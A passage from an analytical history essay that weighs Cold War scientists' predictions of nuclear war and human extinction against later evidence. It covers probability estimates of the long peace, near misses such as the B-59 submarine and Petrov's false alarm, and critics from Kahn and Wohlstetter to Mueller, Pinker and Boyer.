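Szilard was almost as gloomy. In *Are We on the Road to War?*, a speech to students at nine American colleges and universities, Szilard (1962) said that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were "slim", and that war seemed inevitable unless America and Russia changed their behaviour. He did not expect every crisis to lead to war, and thought the dispute over Berlin would probably end in an uneasy compromise. He had a reason to stress the danger, because he was asking his listeners whether they would give 2 per cent of their income to political campaigns for peace. If "slim" meant one chance in ten, he was assuming a risk of about 21 per cent a year. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent a year would have given the decade a 90 per cent chance of passing peacefully. It did pass peacefully, which was nine times as likely on that estimate as on this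 reading of Szilard's.

In 1950 Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or formed a world government. UnHerd scored this as wrong, since none of the three came about. In February 1958, according to a news agency report reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958), he gave the human race an even chance of still existing in 40 years. Humanity's survival to 1998 does not refute this, because even odds allow for either outcome. The evidence about the effects of nuclear war is a stronger reason to doubt it, because even if a war had been certain, it would have needed a 50% chance of killing everyone.

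Russell made his most exact forecast on 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba. His press statement, listed in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64553* (2014), said it seemed likely "that within a week you will all be dead". Two days later he wrote a leaflet headed "You are to Die". The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 64562* (2001) quotes its last line, "only protest gives a hope of life", which turned the prediction into a conditional warning.

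| Forecast | What it predicted | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | 2000 | Unless something unforeseeable happens | None of the three |
| *Bulletin*, 1953 | Midnight for Western civilisation | "A few more swings of the pendulum" | None stated | No date to check |
| Russell, February 1958 | Even chance that humanity survives | 1998 | None in the odds | Humanity survived, weak evidence against him |
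| Snow, December 1960 | Bombs "going off", a certainty | 1970 | No test agreement, a faster arms race, more nuclear states | Wrong, though the first condition was only partly met |
| Szilard, April 1962 | "Slim" chance of avoiding war | 1972 | Unless the powers change their behaviour | No war |
| Russell, 22 October 1962 | Everyone probably dead | 29 October 1962 | None | Wrong |

### The Doomsday Clock

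The *Bulletin* line in the table accompanied a change to the magazine's Doomsday Clock, which had started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. After the Soviet test of 1949, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved it to three minutes to midnight, and in 1953, when both powers had tested thermonuclear devices, he moved it to two. The magazine's own history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, quotes what it told readers each time. In 1949 it denied that Americans should expect bombs "a month or year from now". The 1953 wording was more alarming, but it gave the time left in swings of a pendulum, which have no definite length, and the threat was to Western civilisation, not the whole human race. Aspects of History's *1953* quotes Rabinowitch's judgement that this civilisation would soon "hang in a precarious balance", resting on fear, which describes the danger but doesn't estimate how likely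 war was.

The Doomsday Clock has stood at 85 seconds to midnight since 27 January 2026, closer than ever before, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The board that sets the Clock cited three military operations during 2025 that nuclear weapons made more dangerous. But the board now also considers climate change and other threats, so the setting is not directly comparable with the two minutes of 1953. The minutes have never stood for a probability. During the Cuban missile crisis the Clock showed seven minutes to midnight, because the editor did not reset it for events that passed within two weeks.

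### Seventy-six years without a nuclear war

Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared the superpowers' policy to "Chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The players may well survive one round, but the risk adds up if they keep playing. The same is true of a yearly risk of war. From the beginning of 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, to the end of 2025 is 76 years. If the chance of a nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of getting through all of them is

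(1 − *p*)⁷⁶.

The table applies this to yearly risks that people in or near the American government proposed. The estimates come from *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), a compilation of published figures.

| Yearly risk | Who proposed it | Chance of 76 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, 1953 | 0.03% |
| 2% | Office of Civil Defense, 1970 (average answer) | 21.5% |
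| 1% | RAND, early 1960s | 47% |
| 0.5% | Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 (middle answer) | 68% |
| 0.1% | Federal Emergency Management Agency, 1983 (as an upper limit) | 93% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been a steady 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for this long would have been about one in 3,000. At any steady risk above about 4 per cent, the chance would have been less than 5 per cent. A risk of 2 per cent would mean that the world has been somewhat lucky, and at 1 per cent the odds would have been close to even.

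The long peace is much less useful for telling small risks apart. Suppose somebody in 1950 had given a 25 per cent probability to each of four yearly risks of nuclear war: 10, 2, 1 and 0.1 per cent. After 76 years without a nuclear war, those probabilities would be 0.02, 13, 29 and 58 per cent respectively. A yearly risk of 10 per cent would be nearly ruled out, while 2 per cent would be less likely than before but still plausible.

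Even a moderate risk was enough to worry about. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, points out that if the risk is 1 per cent a year, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime.

### If the risk changed from year to year

Nobody in the table claimed that the risk would stay the same for 76 years. Hirshleifer was writing during the Korean War, at a time of unusual tension. If the risk varies, the chance of peace is the product of each year's chance:

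(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₇₆).

The peaceful outcome therefore limits how high the total risk over the period could plausibly have been, but it is weak evidence about the risk in any one year. Suppose the risk was 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1962 and 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. The chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout the period would be about 21 per cent, almost the same as with a steady 2 per cent a year. If 1962 alone carried a 40 per cent risk and every other year 0.2 per cent, the chance would be about 52 per cent. So the long peace since the 1960s does not show that the scientists exaggerated the danger of their own decade, and someone who thought in 1953 that there was a one-in-ten chance of war within the year may have been right.

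Researchers who want a single figure have to bring in other evidence. In an exchange with the internet pioneer Vint Cerf (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman first tried to set limits on the annual risk of a full-scale war. He thought 10 per cent was too high and 0.1 per cent too low, since one war in a thousand years would mean surviving about a hundred crises like the one over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, as well as others as bad as Cuba. He settled on 1 per cent, with a range of about 0.3 to 3. This is reasonable as a rough guess, but 1 per cent is just the middle of the range he had left, and his lower limit depends on how dangerous those crises were.

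In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered three ways a nuclear war might have started and put the probability of one over sixty-six years at more than 50 per cent. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) cite a study of the same year that put the probability at 61 per cent for 1945 to 2011, or about 1.4 per cent a year.

Statistical formulas still require judgement. A standard rule for events that have never happened, which treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start, puts the risk of nuclear war in the next year at 1 in 78, or 1.3 per cent. Another reasonable starting assumption gives half that. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, instead broke the problem into 14 connected scenarios. This makes it easier to see what an estimate has left out, but each scenario still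 needs numbers. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, surveyed the published estimates and found they differed widely. He thought studying the question could be useful to governments even if nobody ever determined the risk precisely.

### How near were the near misses?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the strongest evidence that the risk was high. After American aircraft found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy blockaded the island, and his military advisers urged him to attack. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at "somewhere between one in three and even" (quoted by Graves in *Time to nuclear Armageddon*). But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, thought the chance of nuclear war was one in a hundred. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* uses these estimates to argue that there is no way to decide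 between such figures, even when two people have the same information.

That is a little too pessimistic, because later discoveries can show what both men didn't know. Neither knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. That was a reason to raise the estimate. Historians have also learned how anxious both leaders were to end the crisis. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew his from Cuba before an invasion could begin. With these discoveries, it looks less likely than it did at the time that either leader would have chosen war, but more likely that one would have started against their wishes.

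The Soviet submarine B-59 could have started a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo, the crew were suffering from heat and foul air, and they had lost touch with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. The incident remained largely unknown until 2002, according to Beard and Bronson, who misdate it to 1963.

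The evidence for the order is weak. It depends mainly on Orlov's memory forty years later, and other Soviet submariners disputed it. Arkhipov had described a different moment of danger, after the boat surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired near it. If the captain had dived at once, he might have thought he was under attack. The accounts agree that exhausted men had a nuclear weapon aboard and might have misread American signals, but they do not show that one man's veto prevented a launch.

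A launch would also have been only the first step. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates the danger that a conventional conflict turns nuclear from the danger that a limited nuclear war becomes an all-out one. With invented numbers, suppose there was a one-in-five chance that Savitsky would fire, a one-in-two chance that the Americans would answer with nuclear weapons, and a one-in-two chance that the exchange would spread to cities. The chance of an all-out war from this incident would be

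⅕ × ½ × ½ = 5 per cent.

That is a frightening risk for one afternoon, but well short of the impression that a single word from Arkhipov saved the world.

The other famous case is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably triggered the warning. The false alarm is well established, and it came at a bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. But Petrov had no power to launch missiles. If he had passed on the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to act, and ground radars would have detected no missiles arriving.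 The main uncertainty is whether his superiors would have waited for the radars.

Sceptics treat such cases as evidence that the safeguards worked. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on nuclear-use scenarios, argues that the scenarios neglect why a leader would choose to use the weapons, and that the disputes in them are often a poor match for such extreme means when compared with real wars and crises. This objection applies more strongly to deliberate attacks than to cases involving submarine captains and faulty satellites.

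The number of near misses supports the sceptics up to a point. If there were 20 incidents, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of surviving all of them would have been only 12 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 82 per cent. The longer the list of incidents, the less dangerous the average one must have been, unless the world was extremely lucky. But 20 incidents at 1 per cent each still add up to a risk of nearly one in five, and one incident could have been much more dangerous than the average.

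### Looking back from a world that survived

The long peace may make nuclear war seem less likely than it was, because people can only look back from a world in which somebody survived. Nobody would have been left to record human extinction, whether a nuclear war or the Trinity test had caused it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow".

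The strength of the effect depends on how often a war would kill everyone. Imagine many worlds like ours in 1950. Let *W* be the chance of a nuclear war by the end of 2025, and *x* the conditional risk of extinction. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share that has seen no war is

(1 − *W*) ÷ (1 − *W* × *x*).

With a steady risk of 10 per cent a year, *W* is 99.97 per cent, and the results are as follows.

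| Chance that a war kills everyone | Share of surviving worlds that have seen no war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a nuclear war nearly always leaves survivors, then nearly all the worlds with a high risk of war contain people who remember one. We remember no such war, so the risk was probably not that high. The selection effect can reconcile the 10 per cent forecast with the absence of war only if a war would almost certainly cause extinction, and the evidence on fallout and smoke strongly suggests that it would not.

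A war that killed most people would leave fewer observers, which could matter if each person counts separately. If four-fifths of humanity died, a person chosen at random from all the surviving worlds would be about five times as likely to live in one without a war as the first line of the table suggests. That would raise the chance from 0.03 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

The problem is serious for extinction itself, because every survivor sees a record without extinction, whether the risk was one in a million or nine in ten. Some philosophers answer that survival can still be evidence about the risk. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies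 to a whole species. The absence of nuclear war also cannot show how deadly one would have been, so estimates of the risk that a war would cause extinction have to come from physics, climate models and studies of farming.

### Why the war did not come

Deterrence is the simplest explanation for why no nuclear war happened. By the late 1950s, each superpower could expect terrible retaliation if it attacked the other. But fear of retaliation is a less convincing explanation where the enemy had no bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain in the Falklands.

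Schelling gave much of the credit for these cases to a taboo, a shared feeling that nuclear weapons, however small, are different from all others. Some of his best evidence was that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to get rid of it. In February 1953 Dulles urged his colleagues to "break down this false distinction", and in October he said that they must somehow remove the taboo. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use the weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thought this was meant more to persuade than to state policy. But in September 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and pointed out that no nation had used a nuclear weapon for nineteen years.

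In the 1960s the Soviet Union moved in the same direction, though it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. It spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which would have been useless if any such war was bound to turn nuclear.

If Schelling is right, the taboo grew stronger with each year of non-use and was weakest when the scientists were most afraid. He did not recall American leaders worrying about breaking a tradition early in the Korean War, because the tradition had barely begun. A scientist who read Eisenhower's remark in 1955 had good reason to think the next war would be nuclear. Schelling did not claim to know what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. Renewed horror at the bomb might have strengthened the taboo, or its successful use might have ended it.

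Luck accounts for whatever the other explanations do not. If the risk of nuclear war had been a steady 2 per cent a year, the world would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of avoiding one until now, while at 0.1 per cent it would have needed hardly any luck. Schelling called the outcome either a "stunning achievement" or "stunning good fortune", without saying which.

Beard and Bronson allow for luck but also credit the scientists. Pugwash did groundwork for the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the ban on biological weapons of 1972. Kennedy had predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, although as many as 56 may at some time have been able to start a weapons programme. This limited spread removed one of the conditions for Snow's disaster. However, Bronson was head of the *Bulletin* at the time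 of writing, so she was not a neutral judge, and the superpowers had their own reasons for keeping the bomb from other states. Schelling thought that the shock of Cuba had helped turn Kennedy and some of his advisers against nuclear weapons, and campaigns had done little to cause that shock.

Russell's part in the crisis shows how hard it is to trace the effect of a warning. Khrushchev promised in a public reply to Russell that the Soviet Union would not act recklessly. Kennedy replied on 26 October that Russell's attention "might well be directed to the burglars", meaning the Soviet Union, instead of to those who had caught them (McMaster University, *your attention might well be directed to the burglars*). Neither reply is evidence that Russell changed a decision. Near the end of his life, Russell asked in *The Last Essay* whether he had done anything to further the ends he believed in,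 including making people aware of the danger of extinction, and answered "Something perhaps, but sadly little".

A warning can prevent what it predicts only if somebody acts on it and the action reduces the risk. People probably did act on the campaign against fallout, since public alarm helped to bring about the treaty of 1963, but nobody knows how the campaign affected the risk of war. On the generous assumption that the risk was 2 per cent a year and the treaty halved it from 1964 to 1970, the chance of a war in those seven years would have dropped from about 13 per cent to 7. The campaigners would then have had about a one-in-sixteen chance of preventing a nuclear war. That would have been an enormous benefit for the effort involved, but Snow would still have been wrong to call the war certain without them.

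## How critics and historians judged the scientists

Snow was wrong to call a nuclear explosion certain, but one failed forecast does not show whether the scientists did well or badly as a group. Critics and defenders have argued about that since the 1950s, and they disagree partly because they use different standards. Someone judging a warning can ask:

- whether it was true
- whether it was reasonable on the evidence available to the person who gave it
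- whether that person expressed the right degree of confidence
- whether acting on it did good

One statement can pass some of these tests and fail others. In December 1954 Russell said a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. Later evidence on fallout and smoke makes that very hard to believe. His fear was still reasonable for someone outside government, since Bethe's more reassuring estimate of 1953 was secret, but he was too confident, because the authorities he named did not support so strong a claim. The manifesto that grew out of his talk led to the Pugwash conferences, which did useful groundwork for arms control. People who accept all of this could still differ over whether Russell was an alarmist or a benefactor.

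### Kahn, Teller and Wohlstetter

Herman Kahn attacked the belief that nuclear war would be the end of everything. In *On Thermonuclear War* he set out what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states" for the United States.

| Americans killed | Years for the economy to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
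| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that most survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives. Among other measures, he proposed sorting food into five grades by its strontium-90 contamination. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food, and animals the most contaminated. People over 40 or 50 could eat a more contaminated grade than children, because most of them would die of something else before the strontium gave them cancer.

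Kahn was probably right about extinction. Even in his worst case, 20 million people survive in the United States, one of the two countries at the centre of the war. His estimates of recovery time are much less reliable. He assumed that survivors would have shelters and supplies and could soon start farming again, and he did not know about the smoke. If Xia's worst case is right, Americans would have had almost no food left by the end of the second year.

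Kahn disagreed with the gloomier scientists about what a war would do, but he shared their fear that one was coming. The political scientist Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, quotes his warning that unless people thought more seriously about strategy, the world would not reach 2000, "and maybe not even the year 1965", without a cataclysm.

Teller complained that people exaggerated the danger of fallout from tests. In February 1958 he and Albert Latter told readers of *Life* magazine that it was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. The comparison with smoking holds up quite well. One cigarette every two months for 50 years makes 300 cigarettes. Someone who smokes 20 a day gets through 365,000 in the same time, and smoking kills about half of such people. If the harm is proportional to the number smoked, 300 cigarettes carry a risk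 of death of

½ × 300 ÷ 365,000 ≈ 1 in 2,400.

The fission products from all the atmospheric tests gave people an average dose of 1.25 millisieverts. At a cancer risk of 5 to 20 per cent per sievert, that dose gives each person between a 1 in 16,000 and a 1 in 4,000 chance of cancer, and about half of those cancers would be fatal. So if anything, Teller and Latter overstated the danger to any one person.

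They left out the total number of cancers. The same average dose to 3.2 billion people causes between 200,000 and 800,000 cancers, and unlike smokers, these people had no choice. The comparison is a good reply to someone who was afraid of dying from test fallout, but it has no bearing on a war, in which a person downwind of a ground burst might receive thousands of times as much radiation within days.

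Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had made his name at RAND, objected to the authority the scientists claimed. In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1963), he argued that skill in physics did not make anyone an expert on war and diplomacy. Whether a test ban would make war less likely, for example, depends on how governments would respond to it and to each other, which a physicist has to study like anyone else. Wohlstetter also criticized C. P. Snow, who had written that scientists had "the future in their bones".

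The scientists' disagreements support Wohlstetter. Bethe and Teller knew the same physics, but Bethe wanted a test ban and Teller opposed one. In *Leo Szilard*, the historian Barton Bernstein (1987) recounts that in 1960 even Szilard criticised the effort to negotiate a ban, because he thought the proposed inspection posts would "lead to friction".

But Wohlstetter's objection applies much more to the probability of war than to the risk of extinction if war broke out. Physicists had no special knowledge of how governments would behave, but they knew a great deal about what the bombs would do. Strategists were not reliable forecasters either. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Wohlstetter had warned that American forces were dangerously exposed to a Soviet surprise attack, but in September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental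 missiles.

### Mueller and Pinker on failed prophecies

Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history and that people have feared them far too much. He accuses Einstein and other atomic scientists of stating political conclusions with an "evangelical certainty" they would never have shown in physics. He gives the fair example of Einstein's claim that war is inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations exist.

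Many of the failed prophets in his book were not scientists, though. In 1945 the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". The historian Arnold Toynbee wrote in 1950 that wars were growing more intense and that the Second World War had not been the climax. Opinion polls regularly found that many Americans expected another world war within 25 years. Scientists who expected war were repeating a common belief, which is good reason to doubt that they had special insight but does not justify singling them out for blame.

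Mueller also accuses the scientists of exaggerating what the bombs could do. In 1946 Oppenheimer said that three or four men with smuggled bombs could "blow up New York". Mueller replies that a Hiroshima-sized bomb on the ground would blow up about 1 per cent of the city's area. That is right, but 1 per cent is about three square miles, and in 1950 an area that size in Manhattan had about 250,000 residents on average. He is less convincing when he repeats a physicist's remark that the largest bomb ever exploded had a thousandth of the force of a hurricane. A hurricane spreads its energy over several days and hundreds of miles, and it produces no radioactive fallout.

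Mueller's most interesting evidence is a count of magazine articles on nuclear subjects listed in an American index, the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*. The index listed more than 400 a year from 1961 to 1963, but only about 120 in 1967, when the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads. The number averaged 71 a year from 1972 to 1978, then jumped to 665 in 1983. Mueller concludes that fear follows political tension and has little to do with the size of the arsenals.

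He presents this as a sign that the fear was irrational, but worrying less could have been partly sensible. The size of the arsenals mainly affects the risk of extinction if war breaks out, while political tension affects the chance of war. If the superpowers had become ten times less likely to fight after 1963, people would have been right to worry less, even with more warheads. It is harder to defend how suddenly they lost interest, since the weapons were still there for the next crisis.

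In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller (2018) offers only two explanations for the long peace: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But the risk could have been somewhere between these extremes. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year would have been alarming, yet the world would still have had about an even chance of avoiding a nuclear war until now.

His argument about Soviet intentions is stronger. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found in the Warsaw Pact's records that all its war plans assumed NATO would attack first. If Soviet leaders never wanted to invade western Europe, people who expected a deliberate Soviet attack overestimated that danger. But a war could still have started without anyone intending it, which was the main danger at sea near Cuba in 1962.

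Mueller also argues that the obsession with nuclear weapons was expensive. The United States spent between 5 and 10 trillion dollars on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. It makes little sense to blame the scientists who warned of extinction for this spending, since most of them wanted fewer weapons. The arsenal grew more out of fear of the Soviet Union than fear of human extinction.

The historian DeGroot, in *Dismissing Doomsday*, admired Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* but thought it overstated its case and attacked "one obsession with another". He pointed out, for example, that Mueller did not need to argue that radiation is less dangerous than people think. He also recalled the view of Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, that a planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case as well as the most probable one. Much of *Atomic Obsession* shows that the worst case didn't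 happen, but this doesn't show that it was implausible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker cited many of the same failed prophecies in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He called the Doomsday Clock a propaganda stunt, and noted that it stood further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. He also argued that constant predictions of doom are harmful, because people who think a catastrophe is inevitable stop trying to prevent it.

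The failed predictions do count against the people who made them, and there is a standard way to measure by how much. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by the formula

score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A low score is good. The table scores four forecasts of a nuclear war, or in Snow's case a nuclear explosion, within ten years. It ignores any conditions attached to them.

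| Forecast | Probability for the decade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Snow's "certainty", 1960 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Szilard's "slim" chance of peace, 1962, read as one in ten | 90% | 0.81 |
| RAND's 1 per cent a year, early 1960s | about 10% | 0.01 |
| No danger at all | 0% | 0.00 |

The gloomiest forecasts scored worst, as Pinker would expect. The best score goes to someone who saw no danger, but one decade is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose the real risk was 10 per cent a decade and the 1960s could be run a hundred times. A forecaster who always said zero would beat one who always said 10 per cent in 90 of those runs, but would have a worse average score, 0.10 against 0.09 (lower is better).

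The literary scholar Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, shares Pinker's worry about fatalism. He defines an extinction panic by the belief that humanity is beyond saving and bound to destroy itself, although he thinks Cold War nuclear fears had a basis in "all-too-real threats". The novelist H. G. Wells fits this definition, since he wrote in his last years that the end of everything we call life was close at hand and "cannot be evaded". Most of the scientists do not, because they nearly always paired their warnings with something people could do, such as ending the arms race, banning tests or setting up a world authority.

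Fear of nuclear war and activism against it seem to have risen and fallen together. Both died down after 1963, and the early 1980s brought mass demonstrations and petitions along with alarm. This counts against fatalism as the usual result of fear, because if fear had made people give up, activism should have declined when fear was greatest. Some individuals may still have despaired.

### Wittner, Schell and the Bulletin's record

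The historian Lawrence Wittner made the fullest case that protest restrained governments in his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003). He used government archives to show that officials worried about public opinion even when they publicly denied it. For example, he quotes Eisenhower saying in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years.

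This is good evidence about testing but weaker evidence about war, because a president who gives up a test to please the public might still use the bomb in a crisis. World opinion also did not end testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and after the 1963 treaty the United States carried out more tests underground than it had ever carried out before. The campaign succeeded mainly by making people worry about strontium in children's milk, a fear that was supported by measurements and did not depend on the claim that a war would kill everyone.

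Beard and Bronson begin their defence with an accurate forecast. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck told the government that using the bomb without warning would lead to an arms race. Its members, including Szilard and Rabinowitch, thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, had expected that to take up to twenty years.

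They also count the small number of nuclear states as a success for the scientists and others who worked to stop the spread of the bomb. Mueller takes it as evidence that the fear was groundless, because in his view most governments never wanted a weapon that was expensive, useless in battle and likely to upset neighbouring countries. In the 1970s American pressure made South Korea and Taiwan give up work on a bomb, which suggests that policy mattered. South Africa built several bombs and then dismantled them once it decided it no longer needed them, which fits Mueller's account better. None of these cases shows that the scientists' warnings were responsible.

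Beard and Bronson concede, as few other defenders do, that the public's demand for exact answers about the size and timing of such risks has encouraged some people to make claims "that have not been borne out". They do not specify the claims, but Snow's would be an obvious candidate.

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell offered a defence that held even if the scientists were wrong about extinction. He admitted that nobody could be sure a nuclear war would kill everyone, but he argued that nobody had the right to gamble with extinction because it would leave no second chance. He wrote that a possibility of extinction and a certainty of it were very different scientifically, but "morally they are the same".

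The argument that a possibility of extinction should count the same as a certainty goes too far. It implies that cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 achieves nothing. It also cannot help anyone choose between disarmament and deterrence, because both leave some chance of extinction.

A more modest version multiplies the harm by its probability. At a conditional risk of 1 in 10,000, the upper end of Oman's estimate, the expected loss from extinction would be 460,000 of the 4.6 billion people alive when Schell wrote. In the same war, billions might starve without humanity dying out. If only living people count, the famine is a far stronger reason to avoid the war than the chance of extinction. Schell cared most about the people who would never be born. If all future generations count in full, even a tiny chance of extinction could matter more than the famine, but philosophers disagree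 about whether future generations should count in full.

### Boyer, Weart and Torres on where the fear came from

Paul Boyer, a historian of American culture, was more interested in how the scientists used fear than in whether they were right. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) he described how, in the first years after Hiroshima, they set out to frighten the public into supporting international control of atomic energy. They told audiences what a bomb would do to their own city. After the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a plan for control, people were still frightened, and supporters of a bigger arsenal could use that fear to argue that America needed more bombs than Russia.

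Rabinowitch had already reached a similar conclusion. He had wanted the *Bulletin* to save civilisation "by scaring men into rationality", but in 1951 he admitted that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". Even so, in 1953 he moved the Doomsday Clock to two minutes to midnight.

Boyer shows convincingly that fear is a poor way to steer public opinion, because nobody controls what frightened people will support. It is harder to show that the scientists' campaign enlarged the arsenal, because the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Korean War would have given the United States strong reasons to build more weapons even if the scientists had kept quiet.

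In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart, a historian who had trained as a physicist, traced the fear back to stories of mad scientists and world-destroying rays told long before anyone could build a bomb. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told British military engineers that whoever controlled the energy inside atoms could destroy the Earth if he chose. Weart thought people's reactions to the real weapons owed a good deal to such images, but he did not think the danger was imaginary. He called the sudden loss of interest in it in the 1960s an "astonishing event", because the weapons still threatened everyone's survival.

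Old images can explain why an idea spreads quickly, but they do not show whether it is true. People made similar prophecies about poison gas after the First World War. Mueller reports that a former British official told the House of Lords that 40 tons could destroy the whole population of London. During the war, it had taken well over a ton of gas on average to kill one soldier, so at that rate 40 tons would have killed fewer than 40 people. Civilians without masks would have been easier to kill, but the claim still far exceeded what experience supported. The fear of hydrogen bombs had much better support, because the Bravo test had left potentially lethal fallout more than a hundred miles downwind. Mueller concedes that Kennedy had more reason than the prophets of the 1930s to say that war might end mankind.

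Torres dates the fear of human self-annihilation to 1954, but Einstein and Szilard had warned of it in 1950, and others had done so decades earlier. Harper quotes Winston Churchill's 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", in which he wrote that mankind now had the tools to "unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". A year later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said much the same about the energy inside atoms, if anyone learned to use it. It is more defensible to say that an old fear gained a measured physical basis and a much larger audience in 1954. New words followed, such as "omnicide", which the critic Kenneth Tynan suggested in 1959 for the murder of everyone.

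Torres also judges the fear by two standards, concluding that Russell and Einstein were right to worry about global fallout "given the best science of the day" but that the fear of extinction turned out to be "overblown". This is fair if "the best science" means the science they could read, but the best science was partly secret and more reassuring than what the public knew. Even the published figures gave reason for caution about predicting extinction, because from February 1955 anyone could work out that covering the world's land with lethal fallout would take thousands of bombs like Bravo. Strontium-90 was a better reason for concern, because early measurements had not yet ruled out the worst estimates.

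### Bethe, Rotblat and Szilard in later life

In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe published an open letter asking scientists in all countries to stop working on new nuclear weapons. He was 89 and one of the last senior members of the wartime project still alive. He felt "the most intense relief" that nobody had used the weapons since 1945, but also horror that governments had built tens of thousands of them, a hundred times more than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined.

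Bethe's letter suggests that the scientists were not always too pessimistic. Many of them overestimated the chance of war, but by his account they badly underestimated the size of the arsenals. Because these errors offset each other, someone who made both in 1945 could have estimated the overall danger sensibly by accident.

In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Rotblat said there was no direct evidence that nuclear weapons had prevented a world war, and that they had nearly caused one. The most terrifying moment of his life had been the Cuban missile crisis, when he thought millions of people were about to die and much of civilisation would be destroyed. Forty years before the lecture, he had signed a manifesto warning of universal death, and in 1995 he still spoke of a mortal danger to the human race. But the immense disaster he remembered fearing in 1962 would have left survivors, which is closer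 to what a war would probably have done.

Szilard died in 1964, too early to look back at length, so the fullest assessment of him is Bernstein's, which is affectionate and fairly severe. Szilard believed scientists were more objective than other people and complained that in Washington they were "on tap but not on top". He thought political problems were seldom as deep as problems in physics. His plans assumed that leaders would stay calm in a crisis and that communications would not fail. One plan set rules for a limited nuclear war in which each side would destroy the other's cities after their inhabitants had left. Einstein had noticed this weakness in 1930, when he said that Szilard tended "to overestimate the role of rational thought in human life".

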